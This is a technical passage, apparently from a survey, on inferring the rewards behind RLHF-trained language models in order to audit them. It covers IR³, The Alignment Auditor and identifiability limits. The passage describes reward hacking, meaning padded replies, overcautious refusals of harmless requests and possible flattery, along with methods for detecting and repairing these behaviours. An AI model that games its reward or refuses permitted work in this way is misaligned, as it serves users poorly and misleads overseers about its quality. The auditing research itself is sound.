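An IRL method that trains a model on its own samples differs from SFT in both the text the model trains on and the score that text gets. Research on forgetting shows that changing only the text can matter.

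Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained four instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown. They measured how much accuracy the models lost on the other tasks, on mathematics and on two safety tests. RL with a verifier improved the target task at least as much as SFT on the model's own correct answers and caused much less forgetting. SFT on answers from a 70-billion-parameter model gained more on instruction following but lost more accuracy elsewhere.

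Removing the KL penalty changed little, except for the Llama models on instruction following, so the penalty wasn't the main cause. SFT on answers sampled once from the starting model still caused forgetting, but sampling new answers at the start of each epoch reduced it substantially. A model can therefore keep more of its abilities by training on its own recent text, without an inferred reward or even RL.

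Their explanation revises the usual account of mode-seeking. They simulated a policy as one or two bell curves that had to learn a new peak while keeping an old one. With one curve, reverse KL lost 0.70 of the overlap with the old peak, and forward KL lost 0.64. With two curves, reverse KL could move one to the new peak and leave the other almost intact, while forward KL lost 0.12. A pretrained model already has many kinds of behaviour, so it is probably closer to the two-curve case.

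In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that how much a model forgets depends on how far it moves from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task. On-policy RL tends to find a policy close to the original among the many that solve the task. This is compatible with Chen, Razin and colleagues' result, because sampling from the policy can keep it close to the original even without an explicit penalty.

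It's not clear that an inferred reward would preserve this advantage. A verifier gives full marks to any correct answer, so the policy can learn the one closest to what it already produces. An unrestricted inferred reward keeps changing the policy until it matches the whole distribution of the staff's demonstrations, including their style. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves, for a simple linear classifier, that fitting style can damage earlier predictions even when every demonstration is correct. A critic that rewards the staff's style might cause the same damage. DITTO's models trained partly on their own replies and still lost some coding ability, though they had only seven demonstrations each.

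The company could separate the two effects with four runs from its SFT model. Two would train on drafts sampled once at the start, and two on fresh drafts sampled throughout training. For each source of drafts, one run would use the inferred reward and the other a general-purpose judge that has not been given the staff's replies. If fresh drafts help equally under both scorers, the benefit comes from on-policy training. If the inferred reward does better with both sources of drafts, the staff's replies contributed something the judge lacked. The company should test all four policies on questions about a product missing from the training data, and on unrelated tasks such as writing code.

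## Reconstructing the reward behind an RLHF-trained model

Suppose the support company now buys a bot that a vendor trained with RLHF, and its managers want to know what kind of replies the vendor's reward model scored highly. The bot may have learned to solve problems, or mainly to apologise and sound confident. The vendor won't share the reward model, but it does supply the original model from before RLHF. The company can then treat the bot as the expert and look for a reward that explains how RLHF changed the original model.

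*InverseRLignment* used a similar contrast between two versions of one model to improve the policy, while the company here only wants to find out what the training rewarded.

### The procedure

1. Have both models answer the same prompts.
2. Fit a reward that scores the trained model's answers above the starting model's.
3. Compare the scores with the original reward's, if it is available.
4. Train a fresh copy of the starting model on the reconstructed reward, and check whether it behaves like the trained model.
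5. Inspect the features that raise or lower the reward.

The company has never seen the original reward, so it can't compare its result with it. It has to rely on experiments in which researchers chose the original reward themselves, hid it from the fitting procedure and then checked how much of it the procedure recovered.

### A toxicity reward in two small models

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, ran such an experiment on Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They used PPO to train each model to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the known reward. To reconstruct the reward, they froze the starting model and trained a linear layer that turns its internal representation of a text into a score. For a non-toxic text $y^+$ and a toxic text $y^-$, the loss is

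$$\ell=\begin{cases}-d & \text{if } d>0\\ -2d & \text{if } d<0\end{cases}\qquad d=r(y^+)-r(y^-).$$

This is a form of max-margin IRL, which looks for a reward that scores the expert's behaviour as far above the alternatives as possible. The loss penalises a wrong ranking twice as steeply as it rewards a right one. In the main experiments, Joselowitz and colleagues used penalty factors of 5 and 10 for the smaller and larger models, and set the minimum margins to the same values.

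They first tried the method on short sentences that describe someone with a single adjective, using fixed lists of toxic and non-toxic adjectives. Before RLHF, 151 of the 70-million-parameter model's 500 outputs used a toxic adjective, and 132 used words on neither list. After RLHF, none used a listed toxic adjective and 499 used a non-toxic one. The reconstructed reward then classified 250 toxic and 250 non-toxic sentences with a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.92, which works out to 79% accuracy.

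The main test used 500 internet comments, half of them toxic. The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of up to 85%, but a figure caption gives 88.52% for the larger model. The detailed results support the abstract. The larger model's reward correctly classified 95.2% of the toxic comments and 74.0% of the non-toxic ones, which is 423 of the 500, or 84.6%. Accuracy on 500 comments is always a multiple of 0.2%, so no single run could have scored 88.52%. The caption may report an average or a different test. The discrepancy is larger for the smaller model, whose accuracy is 84.15% in the caption but 74.6% in the detailed results. In those results, its reward missed half of the toxic comments.

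These accuracies measure agreement with the dataset's toxicity labels. A reconstruction of what the training rewarded should match the known reward, including its mistakes. The larger model's reconstruction agreed with the known reward on 72.0% of the comments. This is only modestly better than the 64.2% agreement of a reconstruction from a failed run, which called every comment non-toxic. Since that reconstruction agreed with the known reward only on comments the reward also called non-toxic, the known reward classified about 36% of the comments as toxic. The larger model's reconstruction classified 61% as toxic.

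In some examples, the reconstructed rewards also responded differently from the known reward when the text was edited. When Joselowitz and colleagues reworded a polite notice without changing its meaning, the known reward barely changed, from 5.21 to 5.28, but the larger model's reconstruction fell from 18.28 to 7.75. When they deleted an insult from a complaint, the known reward rose from 1.28 to 4.13, but the smaller model's reconstruction hardly changed, from 1.37 to 1.39.

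### Pairs that may supply the answer

Joselowitz and colleagues paired non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the starting model. In the main experiments, they drew equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts from a labelled pool. Choosing pairs this way requires already knowing that the training was about toxicity. If the vendor had rewarded short replies instead, the same selection could still have produced a toxicity detector, and the company would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

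The selection can also hide part of the real reward. In the adjective test, the known reward gave about 0.5 for a non-toxic adjective, −0.5 for a toxic one and zero for a word on neither list. RLHF therefore discouraged unlisted words too. They almost disappeared from the model's output, but pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences contain no evidence of this.

One set of results suggests that the labels alone don't explain why the reconstructed rewards detect toxicity. In runs where RLHF had barely reduced toxicity, the smaller model's reconstruction recognised no toxic comments, and the larger model's recognised 18.4%. If the labels had been enough, these rewards should also have learned to detect toxicity. A better control would apply the same selection to a model trained for an unrelated purpose and check whether the method still finds a toxicity reward.

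Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), from the same group, defined the pairs by source instead in their follow-up, *Learning from Failures*. They assumed that each output from the trained model was better than the starting model's output for the same prompt. They trained a second linear layer only on the pairs that the reward ranked wrongly or scored almost equally, using a loss that required a larger gap between the two scores. The method can also use toxicity labels to find misclassified texts, but doesn't need them. They report that training on the resulting reward reduced toxicity more than training on an ordinary IRL reward, and nearly as much as training on the known reward.

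Defining pairs by source is closer to what the company could do, but emphasising difficult pairs is risky because RLHF doesn't improve every answer. If both models give equally good answers to a question, the true reward should score them equally, and forcing a gap makes the reconstructed reward favour an irrelevant difference. Patel and colleagues prove that the extra constraints leave fewer possible rewards, but those constraints can also exclude the true reward.

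### Retraining and repeated runs

Joselowitz and colleagues also trained fresh models on their reconstructed rewards. With 70 million parameters, the retrained model had a 3.49% probability of writing toxic text on a standard set of prompts, lower than both the starting model and the original RLHF model. With 410 million parameters, the original RLHF model was the least toxic, at 23.49%, followed by the retrained model and then the starting model.

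A faithful reconstruction of the reward should reproduce the original model's behaviour, including any toxicity that remains, so lower toxicity than the original's isn't evidence of a better reconstruction. The small retrained model also had a consistently higher average reward during training, and Joselowitz and colleagues suggest it may have been optimising a slightly different objective.

Repeated runs with identical settings gave very different results. Over 30 passes through the data, accuracy ranged from below 30% to above 80% for the smaller model and from about 30% to 70% for the larger one. Joselowitz and colleagues found their best rewards only after many attempts and saw no pattern that would identify them in advance. They attribute the variation to the many rewards that can explain the same behaviour, a problem that *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) addresses by inferring a distribution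 over rewards. But a reward with 30% accuracy prefers toxic text most of the time, so it doesn't explain the behaviour, and some of the variation must come from unreliable optimisation. A company without the original reward would have trouble telling a good run from a bad one.

### The contrastive loss in IR³

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin et al., 2026) uses a likelihood-based loss and doesn't select pairs by content. It assumes that RLHF reached the optimum of KL-regularised RL, so that $\pi_E=\pi_0\exp(r)/Z$, where $\pi_E$ is the RLHF-trained model, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and $r$ is the original reward divided by $\beta$. It avoids computing the normaliser $Z(x)$ by turning the problem into one of guessing which model wrote which response.

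For each prompt, take one response from the trained model and $K$ from the starting model, then shuffle them. The reward has to identify the trained model's response. If that response is number $i$, the probability of the whole set is

$$\pi_E(y_i\mid x)\prod_{j\ne i}\pi_0(y_j\mid x)=\frac{\exp r(x,y_i)}{Z(x)}\prod_{j=0}^{K}\pi_0(y_j\mid x).$$

The product on the right now includes every response, so it is the same whichever one came from the trained model. $Z(x)$ is also the same, because all the responses answer one prompt. When Bayes' rule divides the probability for response $i$ by the total over all the candidates, both factors cancel:

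$$P(i\mid y_0,\dots,y_K)=\frac{\exp r(x,y_i)}{\sum_{j=0}^{K}\exp r(x,y_j)}.$$

The loss is the average of $-\log P$ for the correct response, which is the one from the trained model. With $K=4$ and equal rewards, each of the five responses has probability 0.2, and the loss is $\log 5$, or 1.61. If the trained model's response scores 2 and the others score 0, its probability rises to 0.65 and the loss falls to 0.43. As in ordinary likelihood fitting, any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt remains undetermined. With $K=1$, the loss is the Bradley–Terry loss.

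Apart from that prompt-dependent part, the ideal reward is DPO's log-ratio, $\log(\pi_E/\pi_0)$. Unlike a direct calculation of that ratio, IR³ needs only sampled text and produces a separate network whose internal features the company can examine.

The reconstruction assumes that RLHF reached its optimum, so an audit can miss part of the vendor's reward if it did not. If the vendor's reward favoured flattery but the policy never produced any during training, the model would flatter as often after RLHF as before it. The reconstruction would then show no preference for flattery, although further training on the vendor's reward might produce it.

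### Tests against known rewards

Beigi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model separately with each of five public reward models. For each resulting model, they fitted a 98-million-parameter reward network to 50,000 contrasts between that model and the starting model. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

The rank correlation between the known and reconstructed rewards averaged about 0.86 across the five rewards, ranging from 0.81 to 0.89. This is slightly weaker than the introduction's claim of at least 0.89 in every case. The abstract also gives a correlation of 0.89, which may come from the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which averaged 0.885. Of the responses in the top tenth by the known reward, 91% were also in the top tenth by the reconstructed reward. High-scoring responses matter most for finding reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward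 through features that don't reflect quality.

For one of the five rewards, increasing the data from 5,000 to 50,000 contrasts raised rank correlation from 0.79 to 0.89, but doubling it to 100,000 brought no further gain. The company could collect 50,000 contrasts because samples from two models cost much less than staff replies.

Beigi and colleagues then retrained the starting model on each reconstructed reward with the original PPO settings. GPT-4 compared the retrained models with the original RLHF models, and a 50% win rate would mean no overall preference. The retrained models won between 45.8% and 49.2% of the time. Beigi and colleagues write in their introduction that the retrained models came within 2 points of 50%, which is true of the average (48.0%) but of only three of the five models.

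A further experiment compared IR³ with other ways of copying the trained model:

| | KL divergence from RLHF model | Known reward | Win rate against RLHF model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.046 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| SFT on the RLHF model's outputs | 0.044 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| RL on the IR³ reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO, RLHF outputs over starting model's | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| RLHF model | 0 | 4.55 | 50.0% |

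RL on the reconstructed reward recovered 94% of the original gain in known reward, but removed only about half of the divergence from the RLHF model. The resulting model therefore wrote responses of similar quality to the RLHF model's, but still behaved differently. DPO copied the RLHF model slightly better, so IR³ is worth the extra work only for examining the reward.

Retraining is also a weaker test than it seems. As with *InverseRLignment*, optimising the log-ratio from the starting model with $\beta=1$ gives back the trained model $\pi_E$ however it was trained, even by SFT without a reward. Successful retraining shows that the network learned the difference between the two models, but the evidence that this difference reflects what RLHF rewarded comes from the comparison with the known reward.

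### Breaking the reward into features

A reward network gives each response a single number, which doesn't tell the company's managers what they want to know. IR³ breaks the number down with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an internal state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The last layer of the reward network is linear, so a sum of features becomes a sum of contributions to the reward:

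$$\hat r(x,y)=\sum_i\omega_i f_i(x,y)+c.$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the response, and is zero for most features. The weight $\omega_i$ is the reward per unit of that feature, and $c$ is a constant. Training penalises errors in both the recovered reward and the internal state, so the dictionary concentrates on features that affect the score.

To find features linked to reward hacking, Beigi and colleagues need examples of responses that they know to be hacked. They average each feature's contribution over these examples, giving $\bar H_i$, and compare it with the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of its contribution to ordinary responses:

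$$H_i=\frac{\bar H_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

They flag a feature if $\bar H_i$ is positive and this hacking score exceeds 2. Suppose the company has collected padded replies from the vendor's bot. A feature for suggesting a fix usually contributes 1.5 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and contributes 1.6 in the padded replies. Its hacking score is 0.2. A feature for repeating the customer's question usually contributes 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but contributes 0.7 in the padded replies. Its score is 3, so they flag it even though the fix feature contributes more.

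The score depends on which examples the company collects. If all the padded replies concern printers, a feature for printer advice could also get a high score. To rule this out, the company would need to compare the padded replies with ordinary replies about printers.

GPT-4o described each flagged feature based on the passages that activated it most strongly. For a model that wrote excessively long responses, the 22 flagged features covered elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. For an overcautious model, the 19 features covered refusals, hedging and safety phrases. IR³ found the individual features without descriptions of them, but the hacked examples had already pointed it to length or caution. Beigi and colleagues' claim that it found these patterns without being told what to look for is therefore only partly right.

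### Detecting and reducing reward hacking

The flagged features' total contribution can be used to detect hacked responses. The table gives this detector's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hacked response scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing would give 0.5. In the synthetic case, one reward model represented true quality, and the policy trained on an imperfect proxy for it.

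| Kind of hacking | Proxy reward as detector | Simple rule | IR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Excessive length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

IR³ scored higher in all three cases, at 0.86 to 0.91 compared with 0.58 to 0.79. However, it had labelled examples of each kind of hacking. A classifier trained directly on the same examples would have been a fairer baseline, and without one we can't tell how much the reconstructed reward added.

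Beigi and colleagues then tried to repair the models in four ways. The first three were to train on the reward without its flagged features, subtract the flagged part as a penalty, and set a limit on the flagged part. The fourth, distillation, samples 16 responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest penalised reward if its flagged part is small enough, and runs SFT on the responses it keeps. The table also includes a plain length penalty and InfoRM, which builds an information-theoretic constraint into the reward model.

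| | True reward, synthetic case | Proxy reward minus true reward | Win rate at equal length | Refused harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 3.52 | 1.86 | 50.0% | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 56.2% | 16.8% | 89.0% |
| InfoRM | 3.95 | 1.08 | – | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Flagged features removed | 4.21 | 0.62 | 63.5% | 10.8% | 90.8% |
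| Flagged features penalised | 4.38 | 0.41 | 67.2% | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Flagged features limited | 4.35 | 0.45 | 68.5% | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| Distillation | 4.12 | 0.71 | 71.8% | 11.5% | 90.2% |

Penalising the flagged features reduced the gap between proxy and true reward by 78%. It also cut refusals of harmless requests by almost two-thirds without making the model more willing to answer harmful ones. This is encouraging because justified and unjustified refusals use much the same words, so a crude penalty could have removed both. Distillation used roughly half the compute or less. Its 71.8% win rate may be a misprint, since it is the highest in its column but Beigi and colleagues rank distillation last among their methods.

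### Auditing a production model

IR³ needs samples from the model before RLHF. Vendors of closed models often don't offer these, and a different model would be a poor substitute because the reconstructed reward would also reflect every difference in style and knowledge between the two. The diagnosis also needs about 100 to 500 known examples of reward hacking. The company could use the diagnosis to investigate a problem its staff have already noticed, but Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that it is of limited use for hacking nobody has anticipated.

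Both studies also tested simpler training than a production model usually goes through. Each policy had one reward for all its prompts, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters. A vendor may combine human preferences, safety rules and verifiers for code, and run SFT again between rounds of RL. Comparing the first and last models would then attribute all the changes, even those from SFT, to a single reward. Of the five rewards Beigi and colleagues tried to recover, ArmoRM had the lowest correlation and win rate, which hints that rewards combining several objectives, as ArmoRM does, are harder to recover. That is only one case, and neither study tested whether the method could separate several rewards or identify the stage of training at which a habit appeared.

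## How far a model's behaviour determines its reward

Even if the support company knew the exact probabilities that the vendor's bot and its starting model each assign to every reply, it couldn't fully recover the vendor's reward, because different rewards would have produced the same bot.

### The missing scale and the prompt constant

If the bot is optimal, the vendor's reward is DPO's log-ratio plus a term for the prompt:

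$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the bot. The company can calculate the log-ratio, but it doesn't know $\beta$ or $Z(x)$.

Suppose a question has two possible replies, a fix and an apology. The starting model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the bot gives the fix 0.8 and the apology 0.2. The log-ratios are $\log1.6$ and $\log0.4$, so they differ by $\log4$, or 1.39. That is the reward gap if $\beta=1$, but if $\beta=0.1$ the gap is only 0.14. All the rewards in this table lead to the same bot:

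| $\beta$ | Reward for the fix | Reward for the apology | $\beta\log Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 11.39 | 10 | 10.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.09 |

A strong preference with a heavy KL penalty therefore looks the same as a weak preference with a light one. In *TRAIL-IRL*, Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026) face the same problem with migrating storks, whose routes depend on both preferences and randomness. They remove the ambiguity by centring the rewards and fixing their scale. This convention selects one reward from each equivalent set, but the company can't use it to find the scale the vendor used. If the vendor discloses $\beta$, the company can calculate the gap, but will usually underestimate it if training stopped before the optimum.

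The last column is the highest value of reward minus KL penalty that any policy can achieve on the prompt. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) estimates it by averaging $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the reference model's responses, which requires already knowing the reward.

Rewards for different prompts therefore can't be compared. The vendor may have added ten points to the score of every reply to a billing question and none to replies to a crash report, and the bot would behave the same. A fitted reward network will still score replies to both prompts, but the difference between those scores reflects assumptions built into the network. The company can compare the reward gap between two replies to one prompt with the gap on another prompt, since $\beta$ is the same throughout. If the log-ratio gap is twice as large on one prompt as on the other, so is the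 reward gap. Beigi and colleagues accept this kind of ambiguity in IR³, which aims only for a reward that explains how RLHF changed the model.

### Moving reward between tokens

Token rewards are even less certain, as the "Restart" and "Reinstall" example showed. In general, let $\Phi(s)$ be any function of the text so far that is zero once the reply ends. Then

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

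gives the same optimal policy as $r$. Over a whole reply, the changes add up to $-\Phi(x)$, which depends only on the prompt.

Suppose the vendor rewards only the fix. Setting $\Phi$ to 1 after the opening word "Sorry", and to 0 everywhere else, moves the reward from the fix to the apology:

| | "Sorry" | Rest of reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a fix, original reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| With a fix, reshaped reward | 1 | 0 | 1 |
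| Without a fix, original reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Without a fix, reshaped reward | 1 | −1 | 0 |

An auditor who saw only the reshaped rewards might conclude that the vendor rewarded apologies. The rewards were changed by potential-based reward shaping, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that this changes neither the policy nor the likelihood of the demonstrations. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that more data can't resolve the ambiguity about which reward was used, so an auditor has to adopt a convention or restrict the form of the reward, for example by putting all of it on the last token.

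Different training conditions could also help identify the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that behaviour under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. The company has neither for single replies, because the vendor trained the bot once and appending a token always works the same way. The company could change an agent's environment by giving it different tools, but the vendor would then have to retrain the agent, because the theorem requires behaviour that is optimal for the same reward in each environment.

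### Replies that neither model writes

The reward is most ambiguous for replies the models don't usually give. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, besides the ambiguity from reward shaping, behaviour doesn't determine the reward for anything the optimal policy never produces. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that even as the KL penalty vanishes, the policy maximises reward only among responses the reference model can produce.

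Language models rarely give a reply a probability of exactly zero, but a tiny probability has nearly the same effect. If both models reveal another customer's password once in a billion replies, a sample of 50,000 will almost certainly contain no example. The company can still calculate a log-ratio for such a reply if it can read the models' probabilities. But the vendor's training probably never sampled one either, so the log-ratio would measure how training on other replies happened to change this one's probability.

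### Separating goals from mistakes

So far, we have assumed that the bot's behaviour is optimal for its reward and KL penalty. Without that assumption, the company can't tell whether a habit comes from the reward or from a failure of training. A bot that apologises in every reply may have been rewarded for apologies, or it may have been rewarded for fixes and learned badly.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't determine a person's reward. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward into a policy and contains all the person's biases. A pair fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. Any reward fits any policy when paired with the planner that ignores the reward and always returns $\pi$. Observing more behaviour doesn't help, because the proof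 already assumes complete knowledge of the policy.

The possible harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result that, for any policy an assistant follows, there is a reward under which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible. Without limits on the planner, the assistant can't rule out that reward.

A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair, and show that some useless pairs are close to the minimum:

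- A planner that always returns the observed policy, with a reward of zero for everything.
- A planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of one for whatever the policy does and zero for anything else.
- A planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

In any reasonable programming language, these pairs of a planner and a reward each need only a few lines beyond a program for the policy. No pair that fits can be much shorter, because it must also produce the policy. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward gives another pair that fits and has nearly the same length. Simplicity therefore gives almost no reason to prefer a reward to its opposite.

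The argument also needs the sensible explanation of human behaviour to be considerably more complex than the useless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it has to specify the size of every bias, for example how much more an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. They also note that people disagree about what counts as a bias. But this step is only a conjecture. If people act on something like goals and plans, a sensible pair could contain a lot of information and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. The useless pairs would then be slightly longer because they would contain the same program. This objection weakens the claim that simplicity favours useless explanations, but it doesn't solve the sign problem.

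Extra assumptions can help determine the reward. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar tasks. This doesn't rule out the opposite reward, so they also assumed either that the demonstrator was close to optimal or that the reward was known on some tasks. They tested simulated demonstrators with biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness on navigation tasks. Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but replacing an exact planner with a neural network worsened the rewards by more than learning the planner improved them.

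A known bias can make a reward easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole regardless of the rewards nearby, but an optimist risks heading for the larger reward, which reveals where it is.

The company knows more about the bot than we usually know about a person, because it knows the vendor used RL to increase a reward. That rules out planners that ignore or minimise the reward. The company still doesn't know how well the training worked. It could apply Shah and colleagues' idea of known rewards by training similar models on rewards it chooses and checking how often training failures look like preferences.

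Looking inside the model could also provide evidence about its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls a bet. If her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is high, she seems to want the money. If it estimates her chance from her opponent's behaviour and calls when that chance is low, she seems to want him to win. Her action is the same in both cases. But this evidence is useful only if we know what the algorithm's variables represent, which is difficult to determine for a neural network.

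### The Alignment Auditor

In October 2025, *The Alignment Auditor* proposed measuring some of this uncertainty by inferring a distribution over rewards instead of a single one. It came from the same group as Joselowitz and colleagues' study and, like that study, used models trained with a toxicity classifier as the known reward. It models the reward for a response $y$ as a weighted sum of features, $R_\theta(y)=\theta\cdot\phi(y)$. The features $\phi$ are a language model's internal states averaged over the response, and they stay fixed.

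Before seeing any data, the method gives every weight the same Gaussian distribution, centred on zero. It then applies the Bradley–Terry model to pairs of responses, counting the RLHF-trained model's response as better than the starting model's. The probability $P$ of that preference is the logistic function of the reward gap times a fixed constant $\alpha$. Combining this likelihood with the prior gives the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the pairs. It has no simple formula, so the researchers approximated it by a Gaussian $q$ with a separate mean and variance for each weight, chosen to maximise

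$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}[\log p(\text{pairs}\mid\theta)]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior}).$$

This approximation ignores correlations between weights, so it can hide the ambiguity the method is meant to measure. Suppose long replies always contain apologies, so the data determine only that the weights on length and apology add up to 2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If each weight's prior has a standard deviation of 1, the true posterior standard deviation of each weight is about 0.71, but the approximation gives 0.10. An auditor relying on the approximation would wrongly conclude that the vendor rewarded length and apologies about equally.

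The researchers tested seven models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, from the Pythia, SmolLM and Llama 3 families. The toxicity test used continuations of about 20 tokens, and another test used a helpfulness reward. The table gives results for the two Llama models.

| | Toxicity, 1B | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the RLHF model's response | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
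| AUROC on single texts | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Calibration error, pairs | 0.043 | 0.046 | 0.033 | 0.044 |
| Calibration error, single texts | 0.094 | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.071 |
| Log-determinant | −897 | −1,285 | −778 | −1,184 |

Calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was lower for pairs than for single texts in every column. This fits the theory, because scoring single texts means comparing responses to different prompts, which the method can do only by assuming that the reward doesn't depend on the prompt.

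The log-determinant is the sum of the logs of the weights' variances, so a lower value means a narrower posterior. The researchers take the lower values for the 8-billion-parameter model as evidence that its reward is easier to identify, but that model's sum also covers more weights. If the features are as wide as the models' internal states (2,048 and 4,096 numbers), the average log-variance on toxicity is −0.44 for the smaller model and −0.31 for the larger, so the larger model's posterior is wider per weight.

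### How the posterior narrows

The researchers split the pairs into five rounds and used each round's posterior as the next round's prior. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the log-determinant was −196 after single-round training and −897 after five rounds. With 2,048 weights, this means the standard deviations fell by about 16% on average. AUROC on single texts rose from 0.80 to 0.83, but accuracy on pairs fell from 76.0% to 75.2%.

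They treat steady narrowing as evidence that ambiguity is falling, and say that widening would indicate conflicting data. However, once the fitting has converged, the variance $s_i^2$ of each weight satisfies

$$\frac{1}{s_{i,\text{new}}^2}=\frac{1}{s_{i,\text{old}}^2}+\alpha^2\sum_{\text{pairs}}(\Delta\phi_i)^2\,\mathbb{E}_q[P(1-P)],$$

where $\Delta\phi_i$ is the difference in feature $i$ within a pair. Nothing in the sum can be negative, so the posterior can't widen, whatever the data contain. If someone swapped the labels on every pair, the posterior would be exactly as narrow but centred on the opposite reward.

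### Checks for shortcuts and a test by retraining

The posterior also gives a variance for each response's reward, which the researchers used to look for unreliable scores. They inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to detect the responses to those prompts. The variance had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.71 for the reward's average and 0.55 to 0.58 for the toxicity classifier.

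This check detects unfamiliar text more directly than it detects shortcuts. The variance is $\sum_i s_i^2\phi_i(y)^2$, and the features are scaled to average zero on the training data, so the variance grows for unusual responses. The researchers report a correlation of 0.989 between variance and distance from the training data, but part of it follows from how the variance is defined. A shortcut present throughout the training pairs, such as the bot's habit of signing off politely, would look familiar, so the check would not flag it.

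For the final test, they used PPO to train the starting model on the posterior's average reward. With the reward from the first round, the policy avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from the second round onwards, its responses were fluent and, averaged over five runs, its toxicity fell about as much as with the known reward. This is the best evidence that the extra data improved the reward. But PPO used only the average reward, so the test doesn't show that the posterior's width is a reliable measure of uncertainty.

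### When the features are wrong

A narrow posterior means that few weights within the chosen set of rewards fit well, but the vendor's reward may still lie outside that set.

Suppose the vendor rewarded correct fixes, but the company's only feature is length. In every pair, the bot's reply is one unit longer or shorter than the starting model's. It is longer in 70% of pairs because correct fixes need more explanation. With $\alpha=1$ and a broad prior, the estimated weight on length is about 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.22 after 100 pairs and 0.02 after 10,000. The company becomes almost certain that length has a positive weight, although the vendor never rewarded length. It would find the mistake by running the earlier check on replies of equal length.

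The researchers acknowledge that fixed features and a linear reward are restrictive, and suggest more flexible rewards. These would be less likely to exclude the true reward, but more rewards would fit the same behaviour.

### What an auditor can claim

The table assumes that the auditor has the starting model as well as the trained one.

| Claim | When the auditor can make it |
|---|---|
| RLHF made this reply more likely relative to that one | Whenever the models' probabilities or enough samples show it |
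| The reward scored this reply above another reply to the same prompt | If training was close to the KL-regularised optimum and sampled both replies often enough |
| One reward gap is twice as large as another | Under the same conditions, even if the gaps are on different prompts |
| The reward gap is 1.39 points | Only if $\beta$ is also known |
| The reward was higher on one prompt than on another | Only with a justified assumption about how the reward depends on the prompt |
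| This word earned the reward | Only if the form of the token reward is known |
| The reward favoured apologies, not length | Only after testing replies in which one varies without the other |
| There is a 95% chance that this weight is positive | Only on the assumption that the features, likelihood, prior and approximation are adequate |
| The reward would discourage a reply neither model writes | Not from behaviour |
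| A bad habit came from the reward, not from failed training | Only with evidence beyond behaviour, such as training records |

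## Whether inferred rewards make a model safer than imitation does

Some customers will ask the support company's bot for things it should refuse, such as a way into a colleague's account. The company has examples of staff handling these requests, and it could run SFT on them or infer a reward from them. The safer choice depends on what "safer" means, so the table lists each claim separately. Evidence is direct if an experiment on language models tested the claim itself, and indirect if it comes from a related result.

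| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People can find faults in an inferred reward by inspecting it | Direct, in small or artificial cases |
| An inferred reward handles unfamiliar requests better than SFT | Indirect and mixed |
| An inferred reward makes a model harder to attack | Indirect |
| It does so without more refusals of harmless requests | None |
| On-policy training helps a model recover from its own errors | Direct for accuracy, none for safety |
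| Inference avoids giving a model human goals of its own | None |
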